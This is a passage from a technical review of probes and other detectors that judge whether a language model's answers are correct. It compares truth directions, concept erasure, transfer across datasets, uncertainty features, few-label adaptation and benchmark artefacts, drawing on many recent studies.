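Here $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states, and the matrix $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part of the rescaled hidden state along the line between the two group averages, and $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts the result from $h$.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two groups, such as true and false. One direction is enough in Jiang's example because the two groups' averages differ along (1, 1), which contains both copies. Null-space projection can delete far more. *LEACE* reports using both methods to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. Null-space projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE deleted 17.

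Equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. If three true statements score −1, −1 and 2 and three false ones all score 0, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.33. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, however, the AUROC on the erased domain did fall to about 0.5.

The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time, retrained the probes on the altered hidden states, and repeated the transfer tests. In-domain performance on the other kinds stayed almost perfect, but probes that had transferred to all five kinds now worked on some and failed completely on others. This shows that the kinds of truth overlap to different degrees, because if all five differed from false statements in exactly the same way, erasing one should have erased them all.

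Two domains can still transfer to each other after a third is erased, even if they share no signal that the third lacks. Suppose the first number in a hidden state marks truth in domains A, B and C, and the second marks it only in A. True statements average (1, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B and C, false statements average the negatives of these, and the data otherwise vary equally in both directions. Erasing A removes everything along (1, 1). The true and false averages in A both become (0, 0), but in B and C they become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A probe trained on B still transfers perfectly to C, even though the only signal they share, the first number, also marks truth in A.

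This affects an appendix analysis in which Ying and colleagues estimate how many domains share each part of the signal. The analysis assumes that erasing a domain deletes everything the domain has in common with others. The estimate gives the most weight to parts shared by three to six domains, and little to any part shared by all of them. They call the result a patchwork and attribute some transfer failures to this structure, not only to a lack of variety in the training data. If they are right, detectors trained jointly on more datasets would have less shared signal to learn than their main argument suggests.

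### Do the directions affect the model's answers?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activity of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer of the same type $a^-$, such as another person's name, and measured how the intervention changed

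$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question. The average change was +0.05 for the 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. These effects are tiny. If the model began by giving the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, the ratio would go from 2 to about 2.10 with a typical specific direction and to about 1.86 with the general one. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one, so steering did little to correct mistakes.

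Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so we can't easily tell how much of a change this small comes from the directions themselves. *The Confidence Manifold* makes this comparison for a direction learned from TruthfulQA and tested on other TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, steering along that direction from one extreme to the other lowered the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a random direction. A direction learned from one dataset can therefore influence answers to questions of the same kind. The experiment didn't test whether it also influences answers on other datasets.

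The negative effect of the general direction has at least two explanations. One is that its training data included sycophantic lies, which have little to do with recalling facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The other, which Ying and colleagues allow, is that the general directions may be sums of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. If so, a general direction could help detect falsehoods in every domain without corresponding to any single thing the model represents.

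### Testing on a dataset left out of training

A held-out domain is the harder test because a sum of unrelated signals would fail on it. Ying and colleagues don't report this test for each of their domains. The closest result is for sycophancy, where probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, far below the in-domain score and only somewhat better than guessing.

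*The Confidence Manifold* applies the test to answer correctness. For each target dataset (SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER), it compares a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained jointly on three datasets other than the target. The table shows the average AUROC over the three targets.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
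| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The gains in the five newer models are large, and a sum of dataset-specific signals can't explain them. The GPT-2 models barely improved. They were the smallest models and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

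The remaining alternative to a shared signal is that the target dataset resembled one of the training datasets. SciQ and CommonsenseQA both consist of short questions with a correct answer and some wrong ones, so training on one could help with the other. The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit this explanation. Its score rose by 24 points on SciQ and 23 on CommonsenseQA but by only 15 on average, which implies no gain on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. The results for Mistral 7B don't fit, because the same arithmetic implies that its largest gain, almost 50 points, was on FEVER.

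The average also leaves out HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probe scored below chance. The paper attributes that failure to the signal's direction rather than its absence, since a probe trained on HaluEval did well there. But we would expect good in-domain performance on every dataset if each had its own signal, so this result doesn't support a shared one.

### From false statements to honest mistakes

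All of these experiments differ from ordinary error detection in ways that probably make a shared signal easier to find. In Ying and colleagues' tests of lying, the model had often given the correct answer a moment earlier. *The Confidence Manifold* also uses supplied answers, and calls extending its results to a model's own responses an open problem. When a model makes an honest mistake, it may have no better answer stored, and then its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. They could still reflect uncertainty, such as whether the question concerns something the model knows well.

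In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal more about its own chances of success on factual and mathematical questions than another model's hidden states do. For each target model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question.

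On the full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. But models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones), so a probe on another model's hidden states can do well by predicting whether that other model will succeed. The researchers therefore also tested the probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own hidden states minus that of the best probe on another model's, using the best layer for each. The ranges cover four target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

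| Dataset | All questions | Questions where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| MATH | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (maths word problems) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

On factual questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states had a small but fairly consistent advantage, which grew in the deeper layers. They had no advantage on mathematics questions. The large negative values on GSM1K are less reliable because each pair of the three smaller models differed on only 142 to 216 questions.

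Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success on factual questions depends partly on what a particular model has memorised, while success in mathematics depends on features of the problem that any model can detect. A further test, in which they replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, supports the idea that the probes rely on different information. With these lists, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, where the nouns often reveal the topic, but they fell to chance on GSM1K.

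This may explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that question-only probes trained on trivia fail on maths word problems. Familiar names help to predict success on trivia, but not whether a calculation about savings accounts will come out right. The two signals would then be different, and joint training would not merge them. But this explanation applies only to hidden states at the end of the question. Zhang and colleagues' probes, which read hidden states after written reasoning, transferred fairly well between logic and mathematics.

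## Changing the features, or adding a few labels from the new task

Training on more datasets is one way to make a detector work on a new task. Another is to replace the raw hidden state with measures that should mean much the same thing in every task, such as how sure the model was of each word. A third is to label a few answers from the new task to find the part of the signal that is specific to it.

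### Nineteen features under the same conditions

Papers that propose a new feature often also change the training data, labels or classifier, which makes their results hard to compare. Srey and colleagues kept these fixed and compared 19 features. They trained linear probes on roughly 800 answers from each of seven datasets, then tested each probe on new examples from its own dataset, on other datasets with the same answer format, and on datasets with a different format. The table shows AUROC for seven of the features. The in-domain column averages five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, while the other two columns cover only Qwen-3-8B. Small differences between columns therefore mean little.

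| Feature | In-domain | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
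| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Raw hidden states worked well until the answer format changed, and then lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. The lookback ratio, which measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt compared with the answer written so far, lost even more. A one-letter answer leaves almost no earlier answer text to attend to, so the ratio probably behaves very differently for multiple-choice answers than for short phrases.

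Internal variance was the only feature that hardly changed. It consists of just three numbers. One is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The other two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The simpler of these is the circular variance,

$$V=1-\frac{\|u_0+u_1+\dots+u_L\|}{L+1}$$

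where $u_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, averaged over the answer's tokens and then scaled to length 1. Layer 0 is the model's input, and $L$ is the number of layers after it. If the hidden states at all layers point the same way, $V$ is 0. With only two layers, it would be 0.29 if they were perpendicular and 1 if they were opposite. The third number, the covariance determinant, is larger when the layers vary more independently of one another.

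A probe with three weights can fit little that is specific to one dataset, which is probably why it transfers. But its in-domain AUROC is about 0.07 lower than that of the averaged hidden state. The probe adds little computation, since the model has already produced every hidden state and probability it uses.

Srey and colleagues conclude that features based on probabilities and on variation between layers keep more of their performance on new data. This is clearly true of variation between layers, but the evidence for probabilities is weak. When both dataset and format changed, the ten highest probabilities lost 0.17 AUROC, hardly less than the 0.19 lost by the averaged hidden state, and their final AUROC was lower.

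Single-number features have a further problem, because a linear probe on one number can only learn whether high values go with correct or wrong answers. The transferred entropy probes scored below 0.5, so the direction they had learned was often wrong for the target. The covariance determinant did better on new datasets than in-domain, but Srey and colleagues warn against treating this as an improvement. Probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same target's answers in nearly opposite orders, so some of the good results came from sources whose direction happened to match the target's.

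These three numbers are unreliable individually but make a reliable detector together, because one can correct for another. Suppose that entropy rises with both mistakes and answer length, while circular variance rises only with length. Subtracting circular variance from entropy would then leave a measure of mistakes. It is less certain that the same correction works in other models. With Gemma 3 12B, hidden states again lost much of their lead across formats, but the ranking of the individual features changed substantially.

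Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved in-domain performance for some weak features, including internal variance, but the larger probes generally did worse on new datasets.

### Adding probabilities to the hidden state

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, kept the hidden state and added a few probability features to it. For multiple-choice questions they used the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities. Sorting hides which letter the model chose, so the classifier can't use these features to detect a preference for, say, option A. For short answers they took the negative log-probability and the entropy at each token, and used the average and maximum of each over the answer. The model computes all of these as it writes, so they add almost no computation.

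The classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The next table gives the average in-domain AUROC over three datasets and the average AUROC over the six possible transfers between them. The multiple-choice datasets were MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension) and SWAG (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description). The short-answer datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD and Winogrande.

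| Model and format | In-domain, hidden state | Transfer, hidden state | Transfer, with probabilities added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The added features recovered between a tenth and a third of the loss in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which used Llama 2 7B, a classifier trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA improved from 0.67 to 0.78, almost as good as one trained on TriviaQA (0.80). However, Ha and Vo's main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the probability features. Stacey and colleagues found that the output probability beat nearly every transferred probe on short answers, so the hidden state may have contributed little to these gains, or even reduced them.

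With Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, the added features introduced nearly as many mistakes as they corrected. When Ha and Vo trained on SWAG and tested on RACE, adding the features corrected 473 of about 2,000 verdicts and made 443 others wrong.

The classifier's choice of features helps to explain this. On MMLU and RACE, the probability features had the largest influence on its predictions. On SWAG with Llama 2 7B, they didn't, because the hidden state was more useful. Training gives the most weight to the features that work best on the training data, whether or not they work elsewhere. Ha and Vo tried to give the probability features more influence by keeping only the 300 of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers that correlated best with correctness. They expected the probability features to help most with this reduced set, less with one full layer, and least with five layers. That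 order held for seven of nine transfers in three of the four cases, but for only three of nine with Llama 2 7B on multiple choice. Selecting numbers by their correlation with correctness in the source has the same weakness, since it doesn't separate the numbers that would transfer from those that are specific to the source.

### A larger probe on a middle layer

The most encouraging transfer results come from a method that doesn't change the features much. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the hidden states of a single middle layer. The network has 3 to 37 million parameters, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe. Its input is the hidden states from either the question alone or the question and the answer. (The DRIFT in *PARALLAX* (2026) is a different method, which uses differences between layers.)

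They tested transfer with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (short questions about people, places and things) and MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice exam questions). They used layer 19 throughout, because choosing the best layer for each target dataset would have required labels from that dataset. Most transfers had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. In-domain, with the best layer for each dataset, AUROC was 0.82 to 0.87 from the question alone and 0.87 to 0.94 with the answer.

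Some of these transfers lost almost no performance, but three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes also transfer well between such datasets. Given Srey and colleagues' results with larger probes, the choice of datasets seems a more likely reason for the good transfer than the neural network. Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained one detector on all four datasets. This didn't test transfer, because the training data included every target dataset, but they take the detector's good performance on each as a sign that the features don't depend on the dataset.

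The method's network needs less than 0.1% of the computation the model uses for a single token. The version that uses only the question can run while the model is writing its answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues use this version to send risky questions to a stronger model before the first model has finished answering.

### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

A probe can also learn to predict something other than correctness. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations. To calculate it, one samples several answers to the same question and groups the ones that mean the same thing. In its simplest form,

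$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. If ten sampled answers all name Hartford as the capital of Connecticut, $H$ is 0. If five name Hartford and five name New Haven, it is 0.69. The probe reads a single hidden state and predicts whether $H$ is high or low.

Measuring semantic entropy directly means generating several answers to every question a user asks. The probe needs those extra answers only for its training questions, and then takes about as much compute to run as any other linear probe. Training it also doesn't require knowing the right answers, which may be its greatest advantage on a new task, because a developer with plenty of unlabeled questions from that task could train the probe on them and avoid the problem of transfer.

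Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy probes have advantages over probes trained on correctness. Semantic entropy probes might transfer better because disagreement between sampled answers means much the same thing in geography as in arithmetic, but the hidden-state pattern that predicts disagreement could still differ between the two. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which both kinds of probe did much worse in a new domain.

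Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss a mistake that the model repeats in every sampled answer. If all ten answers name New Haven, $H$ is again 0, although every answer is wrong.

### Watching the score change during a conversation

Deng and colleagues' own method, SpikeScore, uses the classifier's score in a different way. After the model has answered a question, a program asks it a series of follow-up questions, until the conversation contains 20 replies. A classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on one source dataset, scores each reply. Deng and colleagues expected the scores to jump around more when the first answer was wrong, because models that start from a mistake often contradict or correct themselves later. SpikeScore is the sharpest such jump:

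$$\max_k\,\bigl|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}\bigr|$$

Here $S_k$ is the classifier's score for the $k$-th reply. Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give a value of 0.2, while scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3.

This formula has two properties that should help with transfer, although Deng and colleagues don't base their argument on them. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the result unchanged, so it doesn't matter if the classifier rates everything in the new domain too high by the same amount. Replacing every score $S$ with $1-S$ doesn't change the result either, so a classifier that ranks answers backwards in the new domain would produce the same spikes. The classifier still has to respond to the difference between the replies.

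Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on each of six datasets in turn, including TriviaQA, a mathematics dataset and a set of conversational questions, and tested each one on an equal mixture of the other five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high for wrong answers as for right ones, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on. Scores for wrong answers also varied more, so the two groups' scores can overlap despite the large gap in averages. The researchers report that, across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, their method outperformed existing detectors in new domains, including some detectors designed for transfer.

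Testing on a mixture makes the difference in averages harder to interpret. Suppose conversations about mathematics produce bigger spikes than those about trivia, and the model makes more mistakes in mathematics. Wrong answers would then have a higher average SpikeScore in the mixture even if right and wrong answers had the same average within each subject. Separate averages for each target dataset would avoid this problem.

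SpikeScore also needs by far the most computation of these methods. For every answer it checks, the model has to generate 19 extra replies, processing a longer conversation each time. By comparison, Srey and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from only five sampled answers. SpikeScore is therefore better suited to checking a few important answers than to running alongside a chat assistant.

### Labelling a few hundred answers

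If part of the signal is specific to the task, a few labels from that task could help more than any change to the features. Srey and colleagues estimate that a useful probe for short benchmark answers takes 128 to 256 labels. They saw similar gains in a separate test on generated biographies, where probes trained from scratch on 64, 128 and 256 labelled claims had AUROCs of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.78.

With few labels, it helps to restrict the probe. Lee and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with partial least squares, which first reduces the hidden state to a few directions that vary most closely with the labels. Partial least squares with three directions did better with up to 200 labels, while logistic regression on the whole hidden state did better with 500 or more.

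A developer who already has a probe for another task might want to adapt it instead of training a new one. Lee and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, using 500 labelled examples from each target dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of source and target datasets, with the total size of the source dataset in brackets.

| Target | Source | After adaptation | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
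| TruthfulQA | FaithDial (5,848) | 0.716 | 0.926 |
| TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | TruthfulQA (4,135) | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial (5,848) | 0.742 | 0.936 |
| FaithDial | TruthfulQA (4,135) | 0.679 | 0.931 |
| FaithDial | HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) | 0.641 | 0.931 |

The average AUROC after adaptation was 0.703, compared with 0.931 in-domain. Lee and colleagues write that the probe "rapidly recovers performance", which is hard to accept. The average is less than half of the way from guessing (0.5) to the in-domain result, after labelling at least twice as many answers as Srey and colleagues found useful. The comparison also leaves out the probes' scores before adaptation, so it doesn't show whether they improved.

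Training a new probe on the same 500 labels might well have worked better than adapting the old one. Probes trained on randomly chosen parts of the hidden state did well, which showed that right and wrong answers in these datasets are easy to separate, although those probes had far more than 500 training examples. The researchers also measured how well new probes do with different numbers of labels, but didn't compare those results with the adapted probes' results. If the new probes did better, the source data would have hurt performance.

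Lee and colleagues don't describe how they adapted the probes. If they simply added the 500 target examples to the source data, the source examples would have outweighed them, especially with HaluEval-Dialogue, which has 20,000. The results are consistent with this, because the larger source gave the lower score for all three targets. But the larger source's mean shift was also less similar to the target's in every case, which would explain the same pattern.

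It is possible to use an old probe without letting it dominate. With $n$ labelled answers from the new task, one could choose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i z_i)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-c\,\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, except that the penalty pulls the new direction $\theta$ towards a multiple of the old one, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, instead of towards zero. Setting $c$ to 0 gives a probe trained from scratch, and a negative $c$ reverses an old probe that ranks the new answers backwards. A developer could choose $c$ and $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the labelled answers. If the old probe doesn't help, the best $c$ should be close to 0, and the new probe should be about as accurate as one trained from scratch.

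Checking only whether an old probe has reversed takes even fewer labels. By a rough calculation, 20 correct and 20 wrong answers would almost always reveal a reversal as large as the one Ying and colleagues found (AUROC 0.28).

### Thirty labels and a vote among neurons

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, used only 30 labelled questions. Their method, TruthV, uses neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, like Vaddi and Vaddi's study of hallucination neurons, but doesn't fit a classifier. The model reads a multiple-choice question once with each option, and each neuron's vote goes to the option that gives it the highest activation. TruthV selects the 0.1% of neurons that vote correctly most often on the 30 labelled questions, then takes a majority vote among them on new questions.

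Across nine datasets of commonsense, science and dialogue questions, choosing Gemma 2 2B's most probable option gets an average of 50% right, while guessing would get about 30%. Neurons selected on the full training set of a different dataset get 66%. Neurons selected on 30 questions from the target dataset get 70%, and selecting them on its full training set raises this to 72%. So 30 labels from the target dataset helped more than a full training set from another one, although transfer was already good.

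Thirty questions can identify useful neurons among so many, even though a good part of the selected 0.1% could be there by chance. A neuron whose output is random between two options has about a 0.07% chance of getting at least 24 of the 30 right. On new questions, the votes of such neurons would largely cancel out, so the useful neurons would determine the result. Thirty labels aren't always enough, however. With Llama 3.2 3B, they gave an accuracy of 50% on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, while the full training set gave 72%.

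TruthV's task is also easier than that of most error detectors, because it compares several answers to the same question. Anything that depends only on the question, such as its topic or difficulty, affects all the answers equally and cancels out. Liu, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with their best neuron for PIQA, a dataset of questions about everyday physical tasks. Within a question, the neuron's activation reliably differed between the right and the wrong answer. But when they pooled all the questions, the activations for right and wrong answers overlapped too heavily for any single threshold to separate them.

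An error detector usually has only one answer to judge, so Liu, Huang and colleagues added "Yes" or "No" after a response from HaluEval and chose between the two words by a vote among the model's neurons. With 30 labelled examples from the same part of the benchmark, Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 90% on question answering, 84% on summaries and 70% on dialogue. These are in-domain results on ready-made responses, so they don't show how well the method would transfer or whether it would detect the model's own mistakes. The model also has to process the text once for each option, which means two passes for a yes-or-no judgement and eight for a QASC question.

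### Detectors that read only the text

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, or at least to its output probabilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026) describes a method that needs neither. It fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on a record of which questions many different models answered correctly, so that it can predict from the text whether a new answer is correct. The paper tests this predictor on answers from five model families, using MMLU, TriviaQA and Spider, a dataset of database-query tasks. The predictor was more accurate than much larger models were when they assessed their own answers.

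The paper also found that an unrelated model can generally predict whether a language model's answers are correct at least as well as the model itself can. This agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' results for fine-tuned detectors, and largely with those of Ashuach and colleagues, who found that a model's own hidden states gave only a small advantage on factual questions. If the question and answer contain most of what a detector needs, reading hidden states may not be worth the effort, especially for closed models, whose internals outsiders can't see.

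A text-based predictor takes more compute to run than a linear probe, since an eight-billion-parameter model has to read every answer. It also can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't learned, though it may still recognise the kind of question that models tend to get wrong. And a predictor that works for many models won't necessarily work for many tasks. A record of trivia answers is little help in predicting which legal arguments a model will get wrong, so a text-based predictor would probably need examples from the new task too.

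## From benchmarks to open-ended answers and usable thresholds

Most results so far come from short benchmark answers, and most are reported as AUROC. A detector in real use has to judge long and varied text, and it needs a threshold for deciding which answers to accept. Detectors usually score lower in tests closer to these conditions. These tests also suggest that some high scores on popular benchmarks reflected little ability to detect errors.

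### Recognising the task instead of the error

RAGTruth contains model responses based on supplied text, and human annotators marked every statement in them that the text doesn't support. It covers question answering, news summaries and data-to-text writing, where the model describes a business from structured data. With Llama 2 7B, 86% of data-to-text responses contain at least one unsupported statement, compared with 52% of answers and 46% of summaries.

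A detector can therefore do well on the whole dataset just by recognising data-to-text prompts. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested this with a "naive classifier" that labels every data-to-text response faulty and every other response sound. Its AUROC was 0.71. Two trained detectors, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a semantic entropy probe, had published scores of 0.70 and 0.71, and ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, had 0.73 to 0.75. A logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state identified data-to-text prompts perfectly, so a probe could easily use this shortcut.

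A small example shows how pooling tasks inflates AUROC. Suppose task A has 80 faulty responses and 20 sound ones, and task B has 20 faulty and 80 sound. A detector gives every response in A the same high score and every response in B the same low score. Within each task it can't separate faulty responses from sound ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. The pooled data has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a faulty and a sound response. The detector ranks 6,400 of them correctly (faulty from A, sound from B), gets 400 wrong, and ties on the other 3,200. Counting each tie as half, its pooled AUROC is 0.80.

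The next table gives the AUROC that Dubanowska and colleagues measured with Llama 2 7B on each task and on all three pooled.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The signal within each task is modest, and an ordinary linear probe does better than the specialised detectors. ReDeEP combines a measure of the model's attention to the supplied text with a measure of how much its feed-forward layers change the hidden state. Its settings need tuning, even though it doesn't train a classifier. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on Dolly, another set of responses based on documents, when its settings were tuned for Dolly, and 0.50 when they were tuned for RAGTruth.

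Dubanowska and colleagues then tested five detectors, trained or tuned on RAGTruth, on a model's answers to SQuAD questions, and found AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56 when transferred between RAGTruth's own tasks. The team concluded that no method did better than random on new data.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers chose the layers for these tests by performance on the pooled tasks, which favours layers where the task is easy to recognise. Logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 here even when trained and tested on the same task, so it had little performance to lose. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier also transferred fairly well in one case, scoring 0.65 on data-to-text responses after being trained on summaries.

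Other probes have done much better on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes*, whose probes use the hidden states of a second model, reports an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text responses, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. These probes averaged the hidden states over the whole response, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression used only those of the last token. They were also trained on 15,090 responses from six different models. Those models' error rates range from about 10% to over 50%, so a probe could improve its AUROC by detecting which model wrote a response. But the probes also transferred well to question answering in HaluEval, as mentioned earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer is out of reach.

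### Answers that appear in the prompt

*PARALLAX* examines a different flaw in benchmarks. It tests 22 detection methods on six datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B on all six and eleven other models on a few. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A probe could then respond to the wording of the supplied text, even if the model's hidden states contain no information about whether its own answer would be right.

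To measure this, the paper uses a control that compares only the words in the answers. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper treats a method's score as an artefact if it is within 0.05 of the control's. However, the control uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. Its formula also compares the hallucinated answer with the reference, not with the response under test, so it is unclear how the two responses in a pair get different scores.

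A direct comparison is more convincing. The paper's own DRIFT (not the method of Bhatnagar and colleagues) trains a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The use of supplied answers may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes also tend to be more plausible than supplied ones.

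The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, have no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, Azaria and Mitchell's method and the paper's DRIFT both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. According to the paper, most detectors perform near chance, and these two are the consistent exceptions. Both are supervised probes on the upper layers, and the simpler one performs just as well.

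Even this result needs some caution, because the paper gives two values for the text control on HaluBench: about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the main results table. If 0.77 is right, the wording of the answers could explain about two-thirds of the probes' advantage over guessing.

The same two methods scored 0.46 and 0.47 on RAGTruth. The paper says that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there and calls this a ceiling for detection, but its results table lists 0.78 for a classifier that uses the variation in hidden states across ten sampled responses. That score and those in *Grounding Probes* suggest that the low results come from the choice of features and training data rather than from a lack of signal in RAGTruth.

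The paper also tested how well DRIFT transfers between datasets. It reports good transfer between datasets of the same kind, such as from HaluEval to HaluBench (0.725), and a collapse between different kinds. But HaluEval includes answers in the prompt and HaluBench doesn't, so this example contradicts the explanation. Transfer was very poor between RAGTruth and HaluBench, the two datasets without supplied answers. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, ranking most pairs backwards. It scored only 0.437 on RAGTruth itself, so it had probably learned some incidental feature of the text.

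The TruthfulQA pilot by Lee and colleagues also moved from supplied to generated answers, and the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. A useless detector could score 0.477 by chance on a test of this size (447 right answers and 370 wrong ones). But the 0.943 came from a full probe, while the direction transferred to generated answers was just the difference between two averages. In the base version of the same model, such a direction scored 0.815 on supplied answers, so a fairer estimate of the drop is from about 0.8 to 0.5.

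The pilot also reports no score for a probe trained on the generated answers, so it doesn't show how much signal there was to find. Still, a developer who trains a detector on supplied answers has good reason to test it on generated ones before relying on it.

### Single claims in long texts

A long answer can contain both true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text doesn't show which parts to distrust. Srey and colleagues therefore tested probes on individual claims.

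In the study, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters wrote texts on 500 entities, in response to prompts such as "Tell me the history of" a city. The entities covered nine domains: two sets of biographies, plus artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. One language model split each text into factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. This gave between 542 and 983 claims per domain for each model.

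Srey and colleagues trained the probes only on short answers, about 7,000 from their seven benchmarks, and applied them to the claims without further training. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from the first set of biographies. They also tried methods that need no training, such as the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and semantic entropy from five sampled responses. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight domains that supplied no training labels. "Internal variance" is the set of three numbers that transferred best between answer formats in their benchmark tests.

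| Detector | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Internal variance, trained on 256 biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
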